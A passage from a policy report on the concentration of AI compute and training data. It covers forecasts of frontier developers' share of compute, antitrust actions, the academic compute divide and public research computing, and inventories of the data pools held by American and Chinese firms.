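When AI developers put their own chips in data centers, the owners' index could fall even as frontier AI becomes more concentrated. Anthropic, for example, has signed about $530 billion of data center leases, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh 2026). Where it fills those buildings with its own chips, the hyperscalers' share of ownership falls, but Anthropic's share of use rises.

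Open-weight models let a company skip the most expensive stage of training and adapt a finished model with far less compute. Marty and Warin also describe an optimistic school of economists who expect small models trained on well-chosen data to beat larger ones at particular tasks. Marty and Warin themselves doubt that this removes the advantage of size. They think DeepSeek's efficient designs lower the compute a developer needs but leave the owners of the largest clusters ahead.

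Patel's estimates for China are harder to reconcile with that view. He says the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have 100 to 200 megawatts each, against more than 5 gigawatts for Anthropic by the end of 2026. That is a gap of at least 25 times, yet he considers the Chinese models not that far behind. His explanation is that large developers use little of their fleet for any one training run, and he expects the gap to matter more once AI systems do much of the research themselves. Even if he is wrong about that, open-weight models mainly let more companies offer AI. Those companies still need chips, and many will rent them from a hyperscaler.

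### Forecasts

Patel forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable compute by 2028. He reasons that they can outbid other buyers because they earn more from each chip than anyone else. He estimates Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt a year, several times the usual cost of the compute.

He also says that the two companies are getting about a third of the capacity added in 2026, and that the world will add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, for a total of just over 200. Suppose that their part of the additions rises to half in 2027 and two-thirds in 2028. Starting from the 3.3 gigawatts they had at the end of 2025, they would reach

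3.3 + (1/3 × 30) + (1/2 × 50) + (2/3 × 70) ≈ 85 gigawatts

That is a little over 40% of the total. To reach half, they would need almost 90% of everything built in 2028. Their share of compute would be somewhat higher than their share of power, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

The companies' reported plans are much smaller. Parekh gives a little over 15 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2028. OpenAI told investors in the spring that it planned 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Together, these plans total about 45 gigawatts, less than a quarter of Patel's world total for 2028. In the interview that 龙 reported, Patel forecast that the two companies would pass 100 gigawatts by 2030. A majority by 2028 therefore looks too early, although both companies have repeatedly raised their plans.

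Epoch AI offers a simpler projection, which it calls naive. If the two companies began with 20% of running compute and grew a third faster than the world total each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They would pass half in early 2029, or about a year later if they began with 15%, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate. The index for all users of running chips would cross 1,800 once each company had 30%.

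In April 2025, Dean made a more cautious forecast that each of the two or three largest developers would use 15% to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. His model has been fairly accurate so far. It projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million, and OpenAI's share has grown at least as fast as he assumed.

All these forecasts depend on the leading developers' income continuing to grow quickly. Patel says this growth could end if governments stop them from releasing their best models or states block data centers. He also expects about $5 trillion of debt to fund AI infrastructure between 2024 and 2029, which might make borrowing too expensive. Epoch AI adds that once the two companies use most of the available compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For them to keep quadrupling it each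 year, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Slower construction might not reduce concentration, because chips would be scarcer and the developers that can pay the most might get a larger share of them. The investor Brad Gerstner expects the world to add only about 25 gigawatts in 2027, half of what SemiAnalysis forecasts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reply that 40 sites already well under construction will alone add over 24 gigawatts. Their evidence comes from a database that SemiAnalysis sells, but it is more specific than Gerstner's estimate, which he called a hunch.

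China's share depends on factories that are still being built. Patel expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts in 2028, including 5 to 10 added that year with domestic chips. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, even 5 gigawatts would equal about 2.4 million H100e, more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2028. Patel thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, but says that with mostly domestic chips this would provide only as much computing power as about 20 gigawatts of American chips.

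### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities in the United States, Britain, France and Portugal warned in 2023 and 2024 that control of data or cloud computing could give a few companies a lead in AI that rivals could not overcome, as Marty and Warin recount. Since then, the authorities have investigated more than they have intervened.

The second Trump administration kept the 2023 merger guidelines, mainly for stability. The Global Legal Post describes its enforcers as pragmatic and friendly to deals. In January 2026, FTC lawyer Michael Franchak said the guidelines help the agency assess AI mergers because the industry is so volatile (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

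The guidelines' numerical test is poorly suited to partnerships. The owners' index does not change when Amazon invests in Anthropic, which owned almost no chips in 2025. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff instead examined the terms of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to compute and skilled staff, make it harder to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies confidential information about their partners. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

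Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

Cloud computing as a whole has drawn more scrutiny. Corrigan gives Amazon 31% of the world market in early 2024, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%. Those three shares contribute about 1,660 points to the index. The remaining companies could add at most about 360 if none was larger than Google, so the world market could be above or below the 1,800 line. The British market is more concentrated. The Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of customer spending there, which puts the index at 1,800 or more even without other companies. Its inquiry recommended that the authority consider special rules for both companies. In November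 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether the same two cloud businesses should face the duties that the EU's Digital Markets Act places on the largest platforms.

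## Checking what researchers outside the large companies can use

Competition authorities mainly ask whether rivals and customers can get computing power. University and public researchers need it too, partly to check what AI companies say about their own models. If only a competitor has enough chips to repeat an experiment, outsiders mostly have to trust the result the company reports.

### One researcher's share

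The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 worth of AI a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Over 250 working days, that is $600,000. OpenAI values this use at the prices it charges customers, so its own cost is probably lower. The figure may soon be out of date, because Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' use of agents was growing very fast.

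University budgets for computing research are small compared with what large AI companies spend. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) examined 146 leading US research universities. The median university spent $6.1 million a year on computing research in states eligible for a federal program that builds research capacity, and $14.9 million in the other states. The entire $14.9 million would pay for the AI use of about 25 OpenAI researchers, leaving nothing for salaries.

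The $2,400 covers AI agents that help with research, but not the chips researchers use to run their experiments. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute for research. Even if 5,000 people shared that half, they would average about 174 H100e each. Most researchers can't use that much at will, since large training runs take up much of it.

University researchers typically have about four chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on papers about large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and on a survey of 229 first authors. The median accepted paper used four chips, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. The most common chip was Nvidia's A100, and four A100s equal about 1.3 H100e. At the $1.70 an hour per H100e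 that OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025, renting them would cost about $50 a day.

An earlier survey, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), also found that four chips were typical. In April 2024 it asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what they could use for one experiment. Most could use four chips for days at a time, and the better-equipped could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. One professor's college had no computing cluster, only a desktop with four consumer graphics chips. Both surveys recruited people partly through social media, so neither is a random sample.

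### How the gap grew

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large companies and the world's top 50 universities became more active at the major AI conferences after 2012, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, began to spread rapidly. They attributed the growing gap between large companies and lower-ranked universities to differences in access to computing power, and called this the "compute divide".

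In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that researchers had moved to companies too. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, compared the training compute of 650 notable models with that of other models from the same period. Academic labs built around 65% of the models in the top quarter by compute in the early 2010s, and about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up only of company researchers built 81%.

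The same researchers also checked the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. On average, teams with at least one author from industry used hardware five times as powerful as other teams. Around 30% of the teams with an industry author had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

Industry's share has stayed high since then. Companies now produce over 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Allen and Taufer report that Epoch AI found no notable model from academia alone in 2024. These counts probably favor companies, because a model can qualify as notable by setting a performance record, which often takes a lot of compute.

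Counting papers gives a very different result. About three-quarters of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined had an academic senior author, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university. The number of chips used per paper also differed little between academia and industry. Both results can be true because companies can publish many small studies while disclosing little about their largest training runs.

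Chip counts in papers are also unreliable, and only 16.5% of the papers gave one. Hao and colleagues had both the published count and the author's own count for 140 papers. In 46% of these, the author reported using more chips than the paper stated. Some had not counted experiments that were left out of the final version.

### Public computing in the United States

The main public program for AI researchers is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). It connects researchers with government supercomputers, company clouds, data and models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

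In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a lasting service (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The center will run a single website for applicants, train users and coordinate the organizations that supply the computers. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes a monthly cycle for allocating resources, separate from the NSF's grant competitions.

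GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the $35 million award covers operations and coordination, but not research or infrastructure. The award therefore doesn't buy chips, and the computing NAIRR can offer depends on what federal agencies, universities and companies contribute. Some of those companies build the models that researchers may want to examine.

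An older NSF program, ACCESS, offers time on shared research computers. Newcomers can get a small allocation quickly, while larger requests go through competitive review. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions. But researchers at the top tier of research universities made up about 71% of users of such shared national computers from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027.

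The Energy Department has more computing power and uses it for its own priorities. In November 2025, President Trump launched the department's Genesis Mission, which draws on its national laboratories to speed up scientific research with AI. In March 2026, the department invited applications for $293 million in funding, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute every three days in the third quarter of 2026. The first deadline was about six weeks after the invitation. Allen and Taufer warn that such short deadlines may favor institutions that already have partners and administrative staff.

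The department's planned machines are much larger than anything a university owns. In October 2025 it announced two systems for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, with 10,000 and 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the larger one would have 250,000 H100e, about a seventh of what OpenAI was using two months later. Once it is running, an outside team could use only the share the laboratory allotted it.

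### Public computing in China

China's government-backed laboratories have trained large models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organizations built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry. They suggested that the compute divide may be smaller in China, citing the funding and computing support at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In 2021 BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. The model used only some of its parameters for each token, so it needed less computing than a model of that size that used all of them.

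Public laboratories have also depended on Chinese chips for longer than most Chinese companies have. In 2021 Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Huawei trained a language model called PanGu-α on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, equal to roughly 500 to 700 H100s at 16-bit precision. The laboratory later planned a machine of 16,000 petaFLOPS, or about 16,000 H100e, which is a fifth of the computing power at Huawei's site at Horinger.

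Some of these laboratories have a harder time buying foreign chips. In March 2025 the US government added BAAI to its Entity List, so American companies need a license to sell it controlled technology. Export controls can therefore limit independent research as well as company products.

Shanghai AI Laboratory matters more for checking companies' claims. It publishes the InternLM family of open-weight models and runs OpenCompass, a public set of tests for comparing AI models. Running those tests takes far less computing power than training a competing model.

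China is also linking data centers into national networks. The East Data, West Computing program, launched in 2022, directs construction toward eight regional hubs, several in western provinces with cheap electricity. Some cities also issue vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting compute. But the official national total, equal to at least 2.2 million H100e in June 2026, includes commercial data centers, so it doesn't show how much universities can use. Most of the evidence for a smaller divide in China also dates from before 2023, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since built many of the country's best-known models.

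### What four chips can reproduce

Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training on different chips and calculated how long full runs would take. Their test cases included Pythia, a family of open models that outside researchers built to study how language models learn. Its developers trained the 1-billion-parameter version on 64 chips in three days. With better software settings, four A100 chips could repeat the run in 18 days, using 72 chip-days instead of 192.

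Larger models quickly become impractical. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on the same four chips. It was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (0.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.24 × 10²² FLOP

The model used as an example earlier, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 510 times as much. At the same speed, the four chips would take

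510 × 170 days ≈ 240 years

The same chips can do a good deal with a finished 70-billion-parameter model, if its developer has released the parameters:

| Job on four A100s | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Run the model on 1,000 test questions, at 10,000 tokens each | 3 hours |
| Adapt the model with 100 million tokens of new text | 1 day |
| Train Pythia with 1 billion parameters | 18 days |
| Train Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters | 170 days |
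| Train the 70-billion-parameter model from the beginning | 240 years |

The first two times are calculations that assume the chips reach 10% and 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Adapting the model would also require a method that changes only a small set of added parameters, since four A100s don't have enough memory to retrain all 70 billion.

A public machine with 4,300 H100e, running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, could train the 70-billion-parameter model in about six weeks, or about three weeks with 8-bit numbers. One team would need the whole machine for that time. Frontier models need even more computing power. Patel's figure of under 200 megawatts for training Anthropic's Mythos suggests a fleet of up to 150,000 to 200,000 H100e.

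### What outsiders can check

A university group can test many claims about how a finished model behaves, such as whether it answers medical questions correctly or follows harmful instructions, but it usually can't test claims about why the model behaves that way. If a company says that a new training method made its model safer, an outsider checking this would need to train two large models that differ only in that method, because a smaller experiment may give a different result.

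Such checks can overturn accepted explanations. OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in 2021, and researchers credited much of its success to its method of comparing pairs of images and captions. Controlled experiments later showed that the method deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that this correction took three years, and argue that the field's progress would be more competitive and varied if more groups could train models.

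Stanford HAI reports that the most capable AI systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Without these details, a university could not repeat the training runs even if it had more chips.

Several findings weigh against a bleak view of academic research. A survey by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that AI researchers more often named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued. Academics and company researchers also reported similar levels of hardware use. However, CSET ran the survey while NAIRR was still a proposal, and frontier developers' computing power has grown enormously since then.

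More chips also do not guarantee more influential research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analyzed 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. A small group of papers reported most of the computing power, but citations and awards were spread much more widely, and computing power explained little of the difference in citations. These results cover only published projects, so they leave out experiments that researchers never attempted, including any they lacked the computing power to run. In Khandelwal's survey, just 17% of academics said they trained even small models (under a billion parameters) from scratch, and most were dissatisfied with their computing resources.

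Open-weight models narrow the gap the most. Meta's Llama models were the most widely used in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied. An earlier example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. But companies decide which models to release, so they influence what outsiders study. Findings about an open model may not hold for a stronger one that its developer keeps private.

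Researchers can pay to use private models, as any other customer can. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the 1,000-question test above would cost $250. Tests of agents that work for hours cost much more and may need to be repeated many times. Customers see only the model's output, so they can't inspect its parameters or check what text the developer trained it on.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers controlled access to company systems and directing public computing toward safety, security and the study of how models work. With controlled access, researchers could use the company's chips to answer questions they couldn't answer on any university cluster. The company would also decide who gets access and what they may examine, unless a law or contract gives outsiders that right.

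## Listing the data pools of American and Chinese companies

Outside researchers with access to a company's chips would still lack most of its data. Data is harder to count than chips because companies rarely publish how much they have, no single unit suits text, video and purchase records, and several companies can hold copies of the same material. A useful inventory records each data pool's type and size, who can lawfully use it, and whether a rival could get a substitute.

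AI developers draw on six main types of data:

| Type | Example | How a rival could get a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | News sites, Wikipedia | Copy the same pages |
| Private platform content | Facebook posts, WeChat articles | Run a similar platform |
| User conversations with AI | ChatGPT chats | Attract its own users |
| Licensed archives | Reddit, newspapers | Buy a license too, unless the first is exclusive |
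| Commissioned expert work | Model answers written by lawyers or programmers | Hire similar experts |
| Government records | Court decisions, police video | Copy them if they are public, or win a contract |

Public web text belongs on this list even though it is not strictly a data pool, because developers fall back on it when they can't get better data.

Substitutes for a data pool are often imperfect. Marty and Warin use the term "quasi-essential facility" for something a rival can do without, but only by offering a product that customers like less. They argue that large private datasets give their owners this kind of advantage. They also describe the opposing view of Abbott and Marar, who think new companies can get enough from open data, data markets and synthetic data (text that AI models generate). Whether substitutes are good enough may differ from pool to pool, so the inventory should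 record this for each one.

### Sizes that mislead

Companies and governments usually publish the number of bytes stored, users served or tokens processed. These figures don't measure how much data a developer can train on.

In August 2025 China's National Data Administration said the country had built over 35,000 "high-quality datasets" totaling more than 400 petabytes. Plain text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so if all of that were text it would come to

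(400 × 10¹⁵) ÷ 4 = 10¹⁷ tokens

If the 400 petabytes were all text, they would hold almost 7,000 times the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Most of the data must therefore be images, video, sensor readings and other material that takes up far more space than text.

Even a large video collection yields relatively little text when transcribed. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 spoken words a minute, a million hours contain 9 billion words, or about 12 billion tokens, which is less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set. The pictures and sound are worth more to a company that builds video models.

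Counts of tokens processed are larger still. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reports a National Data Administration figure of 140 trillion tokens a day in China by March 2026. At that rate, Chinese AI services process 15 trillion tokens in about two and a half hours. Little of this is new human writing, because a chatbot normally reprocesses the whole conversation before each reply. If a user sends ten messages of 100 tokens each and gets ten answers of 400 tokens each, the model processes 500 tokens in the first round, 1,000 in the second and 5,000 in the tenth, or 27,500 across all ten rounds. The user wrote only 1,000 of those tokens, or 3.6%.

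User numbers can mislead even more. WhatsApp has billions of users, but it encrypts their private messages so that Meta can't read them.

### What the American companies hold

The sizes below are the most useful ones the companies or courts have made public. Most date from 2025.

| Company and pool | Published size | Who can train on it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: search index and search records | Perhaps 400 billion documents (2020); about 5 trillion searches a year | Google, which must share part with approved rivals | Poor for rare searches |
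| Google: YouTube | Over 20 billion videos; no total for hours | Google, and companies a video's creator has approved | Partial |
| Meta: Facebook and Instagram | Over 3.5 billion daily users across all its apps; no figure for text | Meta, for public posts and chats with its AI | Partial |
| Microsoft: GitHub | About 630 million code projects, most of them public | Anyone for public code, within its license terms | Good for public code, poor for private |
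| Microsoft: LinkedIn | Over 1.2 billion members; no figure for text | Microsoft, unless the member opts out | Poor |
| Amazon: purchases, reviews, Alexa recordings | None | Amazon, within its privacy terms | Poor for purchases |
| SpaceXAI: posts on X | None | SpaceXAI; X's terms forbid others to train large models on them | Partial |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT conversations | About 2.5 billion prompts a day | OpenAI, unless the user opts out | Other chatbots' users |
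| Anthropic: Claude conversations | None | Anthropic, if the user's settings allow it | Other chatbots' users |

Google's search business has the best-documented data pool because of the government's antitrust case against the company. In a trial transcript released by The Capitol Forum (2023), a lawyer suggested that Google's search index, the database of web pages its search engine can return, held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Google's search vice president replied that he didn't know the specific number, "but maybe". The figure is therefore weak evidence, and it is also six years old.

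The records of what people search for and click on are more clearly out of rivals' reach. Google gets about 90% of all searches and Microsoft's Bing gets 6%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. Google collects as much of this data in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years:

(17 × 12) ÷ 13 ≈ 16

Google's share of searches is 15 times Bing's, so the two comparisons agree well. Bing's smaller pool also lacks most of the unusual searches. In one sample examined for the trial, Google alone had received 93% of the different queries, Bing alone about 5%, and both 2%.

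This affects AI products because chatbots search the web. The US Department of Justice quotes Michael Schechter, a Bing executive, as testifying that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot might be unable to search for good pizza restaurants nearby if Bing had received too few local searches. "We're only as good as the data that Bing has," he said. Schechter had some interest in the outcome of the case, since Microsoft could benefit if Google were ordered to share its data.

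Google's search division can also train its AI features on web pages whose publishers have opted out of AI training, because the opt-out covers Google DeepMind's models but not those features. Deccan Herald reported in May 2025 that, according to an internal document from August 2024, Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because of publishers' opt-outs. Gemini's whole training set would be around a hundred times larger than 160 billion tokens, so the document doesn't show that opt-outs halved Google's training text.

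Meta says it trains on public posts and on people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not on their private messages with friends and family. In Europe, it also generally excludes children's accounts and lets adults object, whereas American adults have no comparable right.

Microsoft owns GitHub, where programmers store and share code, but rivals can copy much of that code because most projects are public. Microsoft also owns LinkedIn, whose professional profiles are harder to replace. In November 2025, LinkedIn extended its practice of training AI on members' data to the European Union and several other places, with the setting on by default.

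Amazon's shopping records show what people buy after seeing a particular product, and no other American company can observe this on the same scale. These records are more useful for recommendations than for teaching a model to write. In March 2025 Amazon removed an option to process Alexa voice requests on some devices, and since then all requests have gone to its servers. Amazon's cloud division holds far more data than any of its other businesses, but that data belongs to customers, and Amazon says it does not train its models on what they send to its AI service.

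X has fresh posts about the news, and since 2024 its terms have allowed it to train AI on them. In June 2025 it changed its developer terms to bar other companies from training large models on X posts. This gave SpaceXAI exclusive use of a data pool that had been open to other developers, although much of what people discuss on X also appears on news sites and Reddit.

OpenAI and Anthropic own no social network or search engine of comparable size. Their most distinctive data comes from their own users, whose questions, corrections and complaints show where a model fails. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' data by default. Anthropic did not train on most consumer chats until 2025, when it asked users to choose, with training switched on by default. If users agree, it keeps their data for up to five years. It also excludes data from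 business customers, which provide most of its revenue, so its training pool is probably much smaller than its sales would suggest.

### The order to share Google's search data

The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search. Its *Final Judgment* (2025), issued in December, requires Google to give "qualified competitors" two kinds of data for no more than the extra cost of providing it.

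Competitors get the address of each page in Google's index, along with whether it is a duplicate, when Google first saw and last visited it, its spam score and the type of device it is for. They don't get the text, so they have to visit and copy the pages themselves. Google must also share the data from its search records behind GLUE and RankEmbed, two systems that help rank its results. It doesn't have to share its algorithms or trained language models.

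Competitors can use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product, and can't sell it or pass it on. Judge Amit Mehta included AI companies to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to chatbots. A qualified competitor must meet security standards, show that it plans to compete with Google and pose no risk to American national security. That last condition would probably exclude most Chinese developers. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) names Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble renewing their status as qualified competitors each year.

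Google must also answer some of its competitors' searches for five years. The cap starts at 40% of their American searches and falls over time. The order covers only searches by human users in the United States, so a developer can't use it to collect training data by sending Google millions of automated questions.

Tech Policy Press argues that the court narrowed the original proposal so much that it may do little to help rivals. Competitors get the index data once, without the popularity and quality signals that would show which pages are worth visiting. The time of Google's last visit to a page doesn't show how often Google checks it. The court also left out the search data that Google uses to train its generative AI. Google must share the other search records at least twice, but occasional copies would soon be out of date because, according to Google, 15% of each day's searches are new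 to it. In Europe, where a similar rule already applies, critics have called even quarterly releases useless, and few companies are known to buy them.

Google appealed in January 2026. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, the company argued that sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk and discourage rivals from building their own products. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and a group of states also appealed because they wanted stronger measures.

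On May 7, Mehta refused to pause the order during the appeals, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). He left Google free to ask again because the data sharing was still months away. The license terms, privacy safeguards and list of recipients were "far from established", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. Once the government settles the safeguards, Google has up to six months to build the system.

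A technical committee advises on nearly all these details, including how often Google must share data and which companies qualify. In an *Order* (2026) at the end of May, the court limited Google's access to confidential information that other companies give the committee, partly because those companies might otherwise be afraid to speak openly. In the autumn, Google was still objecting that enforcers wanted more than the judgment required (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Rivals have therefore probably received no data yet, and an inventory should still list this pool as Google's alone.

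### Copyright, licenses and paid experts

Whether American developers can train on copyrighted work without permission depends mostly on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. A Google executive told a British parliamentary committee that "we do not believe that we should license" material anyone can read online, Press Gazette reported.

American judges reached different conclusions in three cases in 2025:

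| Case | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors against Anthropic | Books | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| Authors against Meta | Books | Meta won because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their sales |
| Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence | Summaries of court decisions | Copying them to build a competing legal search tool was not fair use |

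All three rulings came from trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them. The judge in Meta's case, Vince Chhabria, wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that authors with better evidence could win.

Anthropic downloaded over 7 million pirated books. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Judge William Alsup considered lawful. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The settlement covered far fewer than 7 million books because it left out duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, and it received no license for future training.

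The penalty equals about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A large developer can afford it, but a university or a small startup can't. Any company with enough money can buy and scan the same books, so Anthropic's scanned library is expensive to replace but not unique.

Websites that control their own archives can sell access. Before going public in 2024, Reddit disclosed data licenses worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed its own agreement with Reddit a few months later. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, accusing it of copying posts without a license.

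Some American AI developers license news archives from publishers. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, then licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. The largest developers spend far more than this on chips, so their main obstacle is getting the owner to agree to sell. An inventory should record whether each license is exclusive and when it ends, since the developer may then lose the right to use new material.

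Token counts are a poor measure of commissioned expert work. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade AI answers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. That comes to around 17,600 hours a day. Even if each hour produced 1,000 tokens, they would take more than two years to produce 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set. Developers pay for this work because it covers skills that models learn poorly from ordinary web pages.

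Rivals can each hire their own experts, but one of them can also buy a stake in a company that organizes the work. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers. Google and OpenAI then reportedly cut back their work with Scale, at least partly to keep Meta from learning about their research. They had other suppliers, so Meta gained little power to withhold this kind of data.

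### What the Chinese companies hold

China's largest internet companies have enormous audiences, but they publish even less about their data than American companies do.

| Company and pool | Published size | Who can train on it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance: Douyin videos | No current official figure | ByteDance, within its terms and privacy law | Partial: Kuaishou, Bilibili |
| ByteDance: Doubao conversations | 100 million daily users (February 2026) | ByteDance, unless the user refuses | Other chatbots' users |
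| Tencent: WeChat | Over 1 billion monthly users; no figure for text | Tencent, for articles on public accounts | Poor |
| Alibaba: purchases and Qwen conversations | About 1 billion shoppers a year (2022) | Alibaba, within its terms and privacy law | Partial: JD.com, Pinduoduo |
| Baidu: search index and online encyclopedia | About 700 million monthly app users (2025); no figure for the index | Baidu | Partial |
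| DeepSeek: chatbot conversations | None | DeepSeek, unless the user refuses | Other chatbots' users |

Gordon gives the figures for Doubao and WeChat. Doubao's is from the Chinese New Year holiday, when companies promote their apps heavily, so its usual audience may have been smaller. Zhang and Xing report in *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* that Doubao had overtaken DeepSeek as China's most popular chatbot by December 2025, and that ByteDance was processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, compared with Google's 43 trillion. ByteDance therefore sees how a very large number of people use AI, but those totals include repeated text, so they do not show how much the company could train on.

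The size of a company's audience is a poor guide to its training data, and WeChat is the best example. Tencent said in 2018 that it does not store users' chats, which remain on their phones and computers. Outsiders can't easily check this, and the company must still be able to detect banned content. But if the statement is accurate, Tencent doesn't have years of private conversations to train on. It does have a huge collection of articles that companies, journalists and hobbyists publish through WeChat's public accounts. Other companies can't easily collect these articles on a large scale, but Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, can search them.

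Chinese companies often keep their data from one another. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao began blocking Baidu's search engine in 2008, so Baidu lost access to one of the country's largest collections of product pages. In December 2025 ByteDance introduced a phone assistant that could operate other apps for the user. Some people who used it with WeChat had trouble logging in, and ByteDance soon switched off the assistant's ability to control WeChat. Adding up the users of Douyin, WeChat and Taobao would therefore greatly overstate the data any one Chinese developer can use.

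In 2024, Baidu also blocked Google's and Microsoft's search engines from collecting pages from its online encyclopedia, Baidu Baike. Chinese Wikipedia is a partial substitute, but it is much smaller.

DeepSeek shows how far a developer can get without a large platform. It described the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3 only in general terms, so outsiders cannot list their sources, but public web text can supply that many. FineWeb, an open dataset that Hugging Face released in 2024, has about 15 trillion tokens of mostly English text from a publicly downloadable web archive. In 2025, Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, including text extracted from documents and text generated by its earlier models.

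Finished models can also replace some of the data that went into them. Gordon reports that Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly with the help of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Meta has over 3.5 billion daily users, so this suggests that even a large user base doesn't supply everything a developer needs. How much this weakens the value of private data also depends on whether public text is running out.

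### Privacy law and sending data abroad

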